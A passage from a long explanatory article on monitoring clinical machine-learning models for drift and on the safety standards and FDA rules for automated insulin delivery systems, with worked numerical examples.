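Suppose 50% of patients normally have a lactate result, and a shortage of tests lowers this to 25%. The average of the two cases is 37.5% of patients with a result and 62.5% without one.

D(P, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.375) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.625) ≈ 0.047

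D(Q, M) = 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.375) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.625) ≈ 0.051

distance ≈ √[(0.047 + 0.051) / 2] ≈ 0.22

The number of patients partly determines whether a distance of 0.22 is large. If a ward admits 20 patients a day and nothing has changed, chance alone will produce a distance of at least 0.13 on about one day in four. With thousands of patients, a distance of 0.13 would almost certainly reflect a real change.

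Small patient numbers can also cause false alarms when a team tracks a model's accuracy. Noori and colleagues followed an intensive-care model in Bern, Switzerland, and compared its AUROC for men and women every 18 days. They used a cumulative sum, which adds up successive deviations so that a small but lasting change becomes visible. The sum briefly crossed its warning threshold in early February 2026. The researchers think this happened because some periods had few patients.

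### Changes without harm, and harm without a change

An input can change greatly without affecting predictions if the model gives it little weight. The Mayo Clinic team therefore sees how important each input is to the model alongside how much it has changed. Without that information, a team could spend days investigating a shift that doesn't affect patients.

Missing a decline is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. In a concept shift, the inputs can look the same as before, so the measured distance between old and new inputs stays at zero while the predictions become wrong. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable warning.

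Falling risk scores can also be mistaken for a sign that patients are improving. The Bern model warns of circulatory failure and uses lactate results. Noori and colleagues studied patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours. The average calculated risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model seems to treat an old result as a sign that clinicians are not worried, much as sepsis models treat a missing one.

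An earlier evaluation on past data had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when old results cause the most trouble.

An overall average can also hide errors in a small group. Noori and colleagues studied a model in New York that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. It predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 59%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they had almost no effect on the overall figures.

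### More alerts at one hospital

Alert rates are available immediately but are hard to interpret without outcomes. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any model, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium.

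At the first site, a community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. That is about 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients for the same 17 or so cases, so nearly all the additional alerts were false. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it came from staff recording more observations per patient. At the second site, a hospital that specializes in heart disease and diabetes, the share of patients with an alert stayed near 13%.

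The study nevertheless found no significant loss of clinical usefulness. It used net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the number of correct ones:

net benefit = correct alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the model raises an alert. The first hospital's sepsis threshold was 2.67%, which means one missed case counts as much as about 36 false alerts. By that standard, 53 additional false alerts count about as much as one and a half missed cases. A nurse who has to check them may disagree, because the formula does not include the risk that staff start to ignore alerts.

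Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, whereas the study of 24 US hospitals found one. But they compared whole years, so a surge of a few weeks could have been averaged out. They also counted an alert as correct if it came at any time during the stay, even after clinicians had made the diagnosis, so their stable results are weaker evidence that the alerts still gave early warning.

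### Late outcomes

Outcomes are the most direct evidence of accuracy, but they often arrive late. A laboratory may confirm an infection within days, while a prediction about survival can take years to check. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that received outcomes without delay raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. When outcomes were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The simulated model made 300 predictions a day, so with a one-month delay it made about 9,000 predictions before the first outcome arrived.

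Some software estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities instead of waiting for confirmed outcomes. If 100 patients with alerts have an average calculated risk of 40%, the software estimates that 40 of the alerts are correct. This works only while the model remains calibrated, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. If the true risk has fallen to 20%, the software still reports 40 correct alerts when there are only about 20.

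Another option is to extract probable diagnoses from written reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system in which a language model reads radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The language model can make mistakes too, so a disagreement only marks a case for staff to inspect.

### Outcomes changed by the alert itself

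A correct alert can look like a false alarm when it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention. Clinicians treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of these cases. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so precision seems to have fallen from 40% to 20%.

If developers retrain the model on these records, it learns that such patients have a 20% risk. It may then stop flagging them, so they would no longer get the early treatment that lowered their risk.

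Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If they lead to more testing, staff will find more disease among flagged patients than among equally ill patients without an alert. In Bern, clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. Noori and colleagues note that clinicians may have ordered some of these tests because they had noticed the deterioration themselves.

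A hospital could measure the effect of a model's alerts by withholding them for a random group of patients, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical concerns can rule this out. A hospital can avoid part of the problem before release by running the model in "silent mode", in which clinicians do not see its output, as the PACS-AI platform requires. Silent testing provides a baseline, but it can't show how accurate the model will be a year later, when clinicians are responding to it.

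### Choosing a remedy

Once a team has confirmed a decline, it has five main choices.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data source | An input has a new code, a wrong unit or a faulty sensor | Does not help if the patients or treatments have changed |
| Recalibrate the model | It ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | Does not improve the ranking |
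| Retrain the model | The link between inputs and outcome has changed for a long time | Needs enough recent outcomes |
| Restrict its use | It fails in one hospital or group of patients | Those patients lose any remaining benefit |
| Switch it off | The cause is unknown, or an error could cause severe harm | All patients lose the benefit |

Faust and colleagues advise teams to look for errors in the data supply before considering retraining. If the Mayo Clinic team had retrained its model while the troponin results were missing, the new model would have learned not to rely on a useful test that patients were still having. Guan and colleagues compare choosing a correction without knowing the cause of the decline to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

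Recalibration can be simple. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to patients with known outcomes:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

Suppose only 20% of patients with a calculated risk of 40% now develop sepsis. Recalibrating with a = −0.98 and b = 1 changes a risk of 40% to 20%, 70% to 47%, and 10% to 4%. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC does not change, but the hospital will get fewer alerts if it keeps its old threshold.

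If the observed risk were 20% because early treatment had prevented half the cases, the same correction would be a mistake. The team therefore needs to know how clinicians respond to the alerts before changing the numbers.

A team that restricts or stops a model also needs a way to tell users. The Mayo Clinic team uses four colored stages. Blue means normal operation, and green means a minor change to the display. Yellow is a warning to clinicians to use their own judgment, for example because the scores are a day old. Red means they should not use the tool until the team has fixed a problem, such as a completely missing input.

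Even when most of a model's alerts are false, switching it off also removes the correct ones. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 2%, the model found 16 of the 20 patients with the disease.

### How much retraining recovers

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that a sepsis model from 2008–2010 had lost accuracy by 2017–2019, and also tested remedies. The table shows results for 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, about 11 of whom developed sepsis. Each model raised an alert when the predicted risk of sepsis exceeded 10%.

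| Training data | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with an adaptation method | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

When researchers tested the oldest model on patients from its own period, it missed 4 cases and raised 25 false alarms. Ordinary retraining on data up to 2016 therefore recovered the missed cases but eliminated only some of the additional false alarms. The retrained model was also trained on about three times as many patients, so newer data may not explain the whole improvement.

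The adaptation method in the table used data from 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes. It trained the model to represent patients so as to hide which period they came from, so that the model would rely on patterns common to all periods. The study tested five such methods on four prediction tasks. Some did slightly better than ordinary retraining and others slightly worse, and overall they did not make the models more robust. This may be because making the inputs look alike doesn't help if the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed.

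The model trained on 2017–2019 data had the fewest false alarms, but a hospital could not have used it during those years because training it required outcomes from the same period.

In a simulation using Toronto hospital records from March 2019 to August 2020, Subasri and colleagues found that updating a model after detecting a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Their best settings used the previous 60 days of data. They report that the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of an unchanged model during the pandemic. A smaller improvement is more credible. A difference of 0.44 is implausibly large because the unchanged model could then have scored at most 0.56, close to random guessing.

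### Short disruptions

Retraining a model during a short disruption can fit it to conditions that will not last. Suppose patients with the same inputs normally have a 10% risk of death, and the risk rises to 20% for two months. A model retrained only on those two months will estimate twice the true risk once conditions return to normal. If developers instead retrain it on those two months and ten normal ones, it will estimate a risk of about 12%, which is much too low during the disruption and slightly too high afterwards.

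The new model may also be ready too late. If developers need two months of outcomes and another month for retraining and testing, they finish a month after the disruption has ended. By then the old model may be accurate again, as happened in Munich.

Retraining can also cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses patterns it learned earlier. For example, a model updated mainly on data from COVID-19 patients might become worse at recognizing a rare bacterial infection. Guan and colleagues suggest including older cases in the new training data or keeping important parts of the model fixed. Subasri and colleagues found that longer periods of retraining led to forgetting.

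Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend that developers consider excluding data from a brief, abrupt disruption when training a model. For a model already in use, they suggest reviewing it urgently, recalibrating or retraining it where new data allow, and pausing automated use until it is safe again. Keeping the old version lets developers return to it later.

A disruption can also make a model look better. Fernández-Narro and colleagues analyzed 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, using models that predicted whether a patient's life was in immediate danger. The models did unusually well on calls from 2020, regardless of which years they were trained on, probably because lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies and made the predictions easier.

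### Why monthly checks can be too slow

Suppose a model scores 200 patients a day and normally flags 10% of them. A sudden event doubles the alert rate for three days. The average for a 30-day month is then 11%, which a reviewer could easily dismiss. A daily check would show 40 alerts instead of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Severe weather briefly reduced the accuracy of a model that predicts whether patients in New York will attend their appointments. Noori and colleagues found this by matching the model's records with weather reports. During heat waves, storms and floods, the share of patients who missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from an already modest 0.646. A wrong attendance prediction does little direct harm, but a sepsis model, whose errors can do more, could lose accuracy just as briefly.

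A short event produces few outcomes, so even daily outcome checks would not confirm a decline quickly. The 22 deaths in Munich's first wave, for example, were too few to confirm one within weeks. Input and alert rates can reveal a sudden change much sooner, but staff may have to restrict a model before they know whether it has become less accurate.

Even a daily check may be too slow for an insulin pump, because a stuck sensor can cause severe hypoglycemia in one night. Monitoring many users can help a manufacturer warn others after someone is affected, but the first person affected depends on the pump's own checks and dose limits.

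## What do safety standards require of the manufacturer?

Before anyone wears an insulin pump, its manufacturer decides which readings the pump will reject and how much insulin it may give. Safety standards set out how manufacturers should make such decisions and which records they must keep, but rarely supply the numbers. For example, none of the documents in the table specifies how long a pump may keep dosing after it loses its sensor signal.

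| Document | Version | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Managing the risks of any medical device | Requirements |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | 2026 | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Guidance |
| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | Developing and maintaining medical software | Requirements |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | 2007, amended 2013 and 2020 | Controllers that regulate a body function | Requirements |
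| AMLAS | 2021 | Arguing that a learned component is safe | Voluntary method |

ISO publishes general international standards, and IEC publishes electrical ones. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the combined text of IEC 60601-1-10 and its amendments, uses "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to comply with the standard and "should" for recommendations. The regulator determines whether a manufacturer has to comply.

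### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It requires the manufacturer to work through these steps:

1. Describe the device's intended use and the misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards and the sequences of events through which they could reach a patient.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
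4. Compare each risk with criteria for acceptable risk.
5. Reduce the risks that fail the criteria, and check that the controls work and create no new risks.
6. Judge the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains, for each hazard and for the whole device.
7. Collect information from use, and revise the earlier steps if it contradicts them.

The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. Top management must set the policy for choosing the criteria for acceptable risk, according to the final draft of ISO's machine-learning guidance (ISO, 2026). Two companies can therefore both comply while accepting different levels of risk.

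The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. The first definition is broad. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, gives the example of a software bug that makes a program display the wrong medication. The bug, the display and the medication are all potential sources of harm, so a team can argue at length about which one is the hazard. One solution is to use the word only for the last link in the chain before the patient's exposure, such as the unneeded insulin that follows a false glucose reading.

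### One line of a risk file

The manufacturer records its analysis in a risk management file. The table shows a hypothetical entry for a sensor that reads falsely high at night.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Insulin that the wearer does not need |
| Sequence of events | The sensor sticks at 200 mg/dL, the readings pass the pump's checks, and the controller gives repeated corrections |
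| Hazardous situation | The sleeping wearer has too much active insulin |
| Harm | Severe hypoglycemia with a seizure or loss of consciousness |
| Severity | Serious |
| Probability of the hazardous situation | 1 in 10,000 patient-days |
| Probability that it leads to the harm | 5% |

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of harm:

1/10,000 × 5% = 1 in 200,000 patient-days

An individual user could expect one such harm in about 550 years. But 100,000 users would have 10 hazardous situations a day and one serious harm every two days, or about 180 a year. The criteria for acceptable risk therefore need to state whether they apply to each user or to all users combined.

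The invented rate is not extreme. It would produce 2.5 serious harms over the 500,000 days of CamAPS FX use described earlier, during which users reported 11 severe events from all causes.

Casus Consulting, another adviser on device regulation, recommends a separate estimate for each level of severity. If one hazardous situation in 1,000 were fatal, about four of the 100,000 users would die each year. That death rate might fail the criteria even if the seizure rate met them.

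### Adding a control

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider controls in a fixed order, starting with a safer design, then protective measures in the device, and only then warnings and training. Suppose the manufacturer adds a protective measure that compares each reading with a forecast. Assume it detects 80% of these faults in time to prevent serious harm and has no effect on the rest.

0.5 harms a day × 20% = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days

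The assumed 80% is close to the 84% of sensor failures that one detector caught in the 2016 study. But that study counted detections, and a detection can come too late to prevent an injury.

The check also creates a new risk, because it will sometimes stop automatic dosing when the sensor is working. If each user has one false alarm every ten days, 100,000 users have 10,000 a day. If one false alarm in 100,000 leads to serious ketoacidosis, that adds 0.1 harms a day and doubles the residual risk to 0.2 harms a day. The check is still worthwhile, since the total was 0.5 without it. If false alarms were ten times as frequent, or ten times as likely to cause harm, the check would cause more harm than it prevents.

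### How uncertain is the estimate?

The manufacturer needs evidence for the probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose it ran a trial of 20,000 patient-days, slightly smaller than the main Omnipod 5 trial, and saw two hazardous situations. Two events are consistent with a wide range of true rates. The table shows the 95% range and what it means for 100,000 users.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
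|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situations per 10,000 patient-days | 0.12 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Serious harms without the control | One every 17 days | One every 2 days | Almost two a day |
| Serious harms with the control | One every 83 days | One every 10 days | One every 3 days |

With the control, the estimate could be anywhere from about 4 to 130 harms a year, not counting harm from false alarms. Even a trial with no hazardous situations could not rule out a rate of 1 in 7,000.

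The table treats the 5% and the 80% as exact, but they are probably less certain than the first number. At a 5% probability of serious harm, there was a 90% chance that the trial's two hazardous situations would cause none, so the 5% must come from simulations, older studies or clinical judgment. If the true probability is 20%, every harm in the table becomes four times as frequent.

When nobody can give a defensible estimate of the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and consider them when evaluating and controlling the risk. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the general guidance on the standard, gives advice on such cases.

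Information collected during use can later correct the estimate. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards body, recommends regular reviews that check assumptions made before release against data collected afterwards. In the example with the control, the manufacturer expects about three serious harms a month from false high readings. Ten reports in the first month would be strong evidence that an estimate was wrong, but one report would be weak evidence that the pump was safer than expected, because users may not have reported other harms.

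### What the machine-learning guidance adds

Until 2026, manufacturers applying ISO 14971 to a machine-learning model relied mainly on AAMI TIR34971, a 2023 report from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. ISO published the successor to that report, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) by NSF, a testing and certification organization. The details credited to ISO below come from the final draft, which ISO members voted on until May 21, so the published wording may differ.

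The new document goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and recommends what to consider when a device contains a machine-learning model, but it adds no requirements to the standard.

On data quality, ISO recommends that the risk team include people who know how the developers trained the model and people who know the clinical setting. They may know what the data mean in practice. For example, a clinician could point out that a missing lactate result may mean nobody suspected sepsis.

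The draft also advises manufacturers to set the model's acceptance criteria before testing it. Suppose a team hopes a fault detector will catch 90% of false highs, but it catches 78%. If the team sets the criterion after seeing this result, it may decide that 75% is enough.

On **changing data**, the draft recognizes that a model may need retraining after a period of use, either at planned times or continuously with each new patient's data. NSF reports that the published text treats retraining, continuous learning and a change to the underlying concept as separate options with different risks. Where performance after release affects safety, the manufacturer's plan should cover:

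- how often to check for drift, meaning gradual change in the data or the model's performance;
- what would trigger retraining;
- when to return to the previous version;
- how to keep track of versions of the device, the model and its data.

This goes further than ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to collect information from use but does not mention drift or retraining. A plan without these items may still comply with the standard, but a reviewer could reasonably ask why they are missing.

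The document also covers **overreliance**, which it calls overtrust. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes a similar problem, automation bias, in which users believe automated information without verifying it. Overreliance can change the estimates in the risk file. If users of a reliable pump stop doing finger-stick tests when they feel unwell, the share of hazardous situations that end in serious harm might rise from 5% to 10%. That would double the number of serious harms even though the sensor and software are unchanged.

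One annex to ISO/TS 24971-2 sorts devices into six levels of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. Another has a 15-row table of example hazards and possible controls, which NSF considers the most useful part of the document.

### Criticisms of the guidance

The document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this exclusion self-contradictory, because such models fit the document's own definition of machine learning. It is also unclear whether the document covers mixed cases, such as a language model that is only allowed to choose between "urgent" and "not urgent". The manufacturer has to decide whether its device is covered and justify the decision in the risk file. ISO 14971 still applies to excluded devices, so their manufacturers have the same duties but less advice on how to meet them.

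NSF also criticizes the document for naming problems without explaining how to measure them. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting drift and the number of patients to test, but does not develop either. No single threshold would suit every device, because chance variation depends on the number of patients, but the document could have described how to calculate a suitable one.

NSF also finds that the document assumes a model with a limited range of outputs that can be compared with a right answer. That assumption suits a program that looks for fractures. It may suit a learned insulin controller less well, because nobody can observe the correct dose, only how glucose changed after the dose the pump gave.

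These are the views of one organization, NSF, which judges the document favorably overall. It calls the document good reference material but says manufacturers should not use it as a checklist.

### IEC 62304 and faulty inputs

IEC 62304 governs how a company develops and maintains medical software. It sorts software into three classes by the worst injury a failure could contribute to, after accounting for controls outside the software. Class C, the strictest, covers death and serious injury, so an insulin controller would normally belong to it. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, however unlikely.

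IEC 62304 requires a written specification of the software's inputs, outputs and alarms. It lists ranges, limits and default values only as examples of what to include. For glucose, a manufacturer might specify a number from 40 to 400 in mg/dL every five minutes, and state what the software does with a reading of 401, a reading in mmol/L or no reading at all. If the risk file lists the software's rejection of such values as a risk control, that rejection becomes a software requirement that the team has to test. The standard does not set a limit on the number of missing readings.

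For class C software, the manufacturer must also set acceptance criteria for fault handling and boundary conditions where relevant. If the conjecture about the Tandem trend fault is right, a test with readings of 255 and 256 mg/dL on either side of a data gap might have revealed the fault.

IEC 62304 has no specific requirements for training data, and IEC states that the standard does not cover validation or final release. A company can therefore follow it carefully and still release a poor model, or one that nobody has tested on people over 70.

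The second edition is still a draft, and IEC's *Health software* lists it as a project. IntuitionLabs, a software company that tracks the revision, reports that publication may be delayed until 2029. In the July 2026 working draft, the guidance on AI was in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

### IEC 60601-1-10 and closed-loop control

IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment to control it, whether the controller is a neural network or designed by hand. FDA's closed-loop guidance also covers automated insulin delivery. It gives no specific advice on machine learning but recommends that manufacturers discuss their plans for learned controllers with FDA.

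A device that only stops treatment at a limit falls outside the standard. IEC's example is equipment that stops a sedative infusion when blood oxygen falls too low. If the equipment also restarts the infusion when oxygen recovers, the standard applies. By the same reasoning, it should apply to an insulin pump that suspends delivery at low glucose and resumes when glucose rises, even if the pump has no other automation.

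The standard addresses faulty inputs by requiring manufacturers to analyze and control disturbances to the loop, as *Closed-loop systems* explains. Manufacturers must also consider delays, sensor effects and differences in how patients respond. They should limit the output range where necessary, for example by capping insulin. According to Intertek's *Managing Risk in Automated Medical Device Control Systems*, manufacturers are expected to ensure that sensor data is reliable, limit unsafe treatment and keep the device operating safely during faults, but they can choose the algorithm.

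If a device needs a fallback mode, the standard sets requirements for the accompanying alarms. According to FDA's definition, reproduced by the regulatory news site RegDesk, a device enters fallback mode when closed-loop control stops because the device has detected a fault, so a lost signal should trigger it. The manufacturer chooses the response, such as preset basal insulin or suspension, and has to justify that choice in the risk file.

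The 2020 amendment also requires the device to provide a log of the target, the measured value and the controller's output. In the stuck-sensor example, the log would show the false readings and the correction doses, but not the wearer's true glucose unless someone had entered a finger-stick result. The manufacturer must base the log's detail and duration on the hazards it has identified. The amendment recommends but does not require that the log be able to store the data for a reasonable period.

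Manufacturers must also describe how patients differ from one another and how one patient changes over time. If they use a mathematical model of the patient, they have to justify it and state its limits and uncertainty. For an insulin pump, this means testing the controller with the patient's usual correction factor and with factors changed by illness and exercise. The IEC warns that ordinary software validation alone may not ensure acceptable risk under all such conditions.

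### Safety cases and AMLAS

None of the four standards in the table requires a safety case, which connects the hazards and controls listed in a risk file in one argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments, and call it the most widely used way to show that an autonomous system meets its safety requirements.

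AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, each with its own claims and evidence. The table applies the stages to an imaginary neural network that sets insulin doses.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The team knows how the network could contribute to harm | Description of the pump, its users and its hazards |
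| Safety requirements | Limiting unneeded insulin to one unit in four hours keeps the risk acceptable | Analysis of what larger overdoses would do |
| Data | The data represent the intended users and conditions | Counts by age, illness and sensor type, and known gaps |
| Training | The team had good reasons for its choice of model and settings | Alternatives considered and results of internal tests |
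| Verification | The network stays within the limit on data its developers have not used | Results from independent testers |
| Deployment | The network stays within the limit inside the real pump | Tests of the whole system, monitoring and fallback |

If a claim fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. Hodge and colleagues note, for instance, that a model may need more data or different requirements if it fails verification.

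Suppose the manufacturer claims that a stuck sensor leads to more than one unit of unneeded insulin less than once in a million patient-days. Direct evidence would require about three million patient-days without such an overdose, which would take 82 years in a trial with 100 people.

The team can instead divide the claim into parts that it can test. Suppose that data from earlier products show that sensors stick once in 10,000 patient-days. Testers then simulate 1,000 stuck sensors, and none leads to an overdose above the limit. The true share of stuck sensors that do so is then probably below 0.3%, and

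1/10,000 × 0.3% = 3 in 10 million patient-days

This is comfortably within the claimed limit, and the tests might take a day. Each simulated fault tests the pump's response, so the team does not have to wait for real faults to occur.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The calculation assumes that the simulated faults resemble real ones. Suppose every simulated stuck sensor repeats exactly 200 mg/dL, and the pump detects the fault because the readings are identical. Readings from some real stuck sensors may instead vary between 198 and 202 mg/dL while true glucose falls. If a tenth of stuck sensors behave this way and the pump misses them all, overdoses above the limit occur once in 100,000 patient-days, ten times the claimed maximum, even though the arithmetic and test results in the safety case are correct.

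Critics of safety cases object that a good argument can hide such an assumption. Those who write the case usually want the product approved, so they may look harder for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

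Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval rests on assumptions, and that a safety case at least puts them in writing, where a reviewer can challenge them. For example, an independent tester who reads "all simulated faults were constant" can ask for tests of faults with noise. Hodge and colleagues add that the case has to remain valid throughout the device's life. The device should keep checking whether it meets its safety requirements and log any evidence that it does not.

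The reply is convincing for assumptions that have been written down and that the device can check. With 100,000 users, the pumps should encounter about ten stuck sensors a day, so a threefold rise in detected faults would be obvious within days. But a pump cannot count the faults it fails to recognize, so the manufacturer would need outside evidence to find them, such as finger-stick results that disagree with the sensor or reports of unexplained low blood sugar.

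## What do regulators require before and after a device is sold?

Safety standards leave most numerical limits to the manufacturer, but regulators set some in law. FDA has set legal limits for the sensors that send data to automated insulin delivery (AID) systems.

FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and class III is the strictest. A new type of device starts in class III automatically. Its manufacturer can ask for class II through De Novo classification. If FDA agrees, it sets "special controls", which are legal requirements for every device of that type. Manufacturers of later devices can use the shorter 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

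The three parts of an AID system each went through this process. FDA published the rules in 2022.

| Part | First device | FDA's decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous glucose monitor (CGM) | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 | 21 CFR 862.1355 |
| Pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 | 21 CFR 880.5730 |
| Controller | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 | 21 CFR 862.1356 |

### How accurate must the sensor be?

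FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study that compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose. The table shows what share of an adult group's readings must fall within set margins of the laboratory value. The margins are in mg/dL for readings below 70 mg/dL and in percent for higher readings.

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
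|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | More than 85% | More than 98% |
| 70–180 | More than 70% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 | More than 80% | More than 99% |

Over the whole measuring range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value.

The observed share has to be higher than these figures, because the limit applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence range. With 100 independent readings between 70 and 180, about 77 would have to be within 15%. With 1,000 readings, about 724 would be enough. (Readings from one person are not independent, so a real study needs more.)

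The sensor may also never read below 70 when the blood value is above 180, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70.

The sensor stuck at 200 mg/dL in the earlier example shows how much error the rule allows. When true glucose is 120, the reading is 67% too high, and the rule allows errors that large in just under 1% of readings above 180. The reading breaks an absolute limit only when true glucose drops below 70, and by then the controller has given three doses.

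The rule also limits false trends. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute while it is really falling by more than 2, and the same applies in the other direction. But a false rise of 4 mg/dL per minute in someone whose glucose is steady does not count against this limit.

These figures describe the sensors in a study, not every sensor sold. Suppose a sensor gets stuck once in every 10,000 days of wear. A study in which 300 people each wear one for ten days has about a 26% chance of including at least one such fault, and staff would measure it only if they were taking blood samples at the time.

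Other controls address some causes of false readings. The sensor must perform acceptably despite medications, foods and other substances likely to be in users' bodies. Manufacturers must also check during production and at release that sensors still meet the specifications, which matters for faults like the one Abbott traced to a single production line.

Meeting the accuracy limits does not automatically qualify a sensor for use with a pump that doses by itself. Under the same rule, FDA has a separate product code for CGMs that are not intended for AID systems and whose users make treatment decisions themselves.

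### When data are missing or out of bounds

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) must not have gaps in its data that would prevent a connected device from working as intended, and its label must describe how often gaps occur and how long they last. FDA does not set a maximum gap length in minutes.

The controller has to handle the gaps that remain. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires evidence that treatment stays safe when communication stops and when it starts again. Reconnection needs its own tests because the controller then has both old and new readings. The Tandem trend fault, for example, appeared in readings next to a gap.

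The manufacturer chooses how the device responds to missing sensor data. Like the Omnipod 6, the Omnipod 5 restricts insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data. According to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, it also restricts insulin while a new sensor warms up, and resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives.

The pump needs its own fallback because it can lose contact with the controller while the sensor is working. Suppose the controller has raised insulin delivery from 0.8 to 2 units an hour to treat high glucose, and the connection then fails. If the pump continued at 2 units an hour for two hours, it would deliver 2.4 units more than at the usual background rate. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin could lower glucose by 120 mg/dL. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) gives a return to a safe preprogrammed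 rate as an example of a suitable response.

Both the controller and the pump must also keep operating safely when they receive data outside the specified bounds. If the bounds were 40–400 mg/dL, this requirement would cover a glucose reading of 14 but not a false reading of 200. For false values within the bounds, the manufacturer has to rely on a more general requirement to identify the hazards, control them and test every control in the final design.

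The pump rule lets the manufacturer set its own accuracy specification, whereas the CGM rule sets the figures itself. The manufacturer must test the pump against that specification under foreseeable conditions, such as temperature and pressure changes, and publish the results on the label. One acceptable format gives the total volume delivered after 1, 6 and 12 hours by a typical pump and by the pumps that delivered the least and the most. The pump must also detect blockages within a "clinically relevant timeframe", which FDA does not define in minutes.

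### Who is responsible when three companies supply the parts?

A person may wear one company's sensor and another company's pump, with a controller from a third. FDA makes the controller's manufacturer mostly responsible for ensuring that the devices work together. The manufacturer must specify how well the sensor and pump have to perform, plan how to ensure that they do, and test the connections. The label must list the compatible devices by name. Unless FDA agrees to an alternative, the controller may take readings only from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) cleared under the CGM rule and send commands only to a pump cleared under the pump rule.

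The controller's manufacturer also needs a plan for how the companies will divide the work after sale, including handling complaints, conducting investigations and reporting injuries. Without one, a user might report an unexplained episode of low blood sugar to the pump company, which might find that the pump worked correctly and close the case without the sensor company ever hearing of it.

Records from the devices can help locate a fault. The table uses the 1.08-unit correction dose from the earlier example.

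| What the records show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Controller ordered 1.08 units; pump delivered 1.08; a finger-stick test disagreed with the CGM | Sensor |
| Controller ordered 1.08 units; pump delivered 2 | Pump, or the link between controller and pump |
| CGM sent 120 mg/dL; controller calculated the dose from 200 | Link between CGM and controller, or the controller's software |

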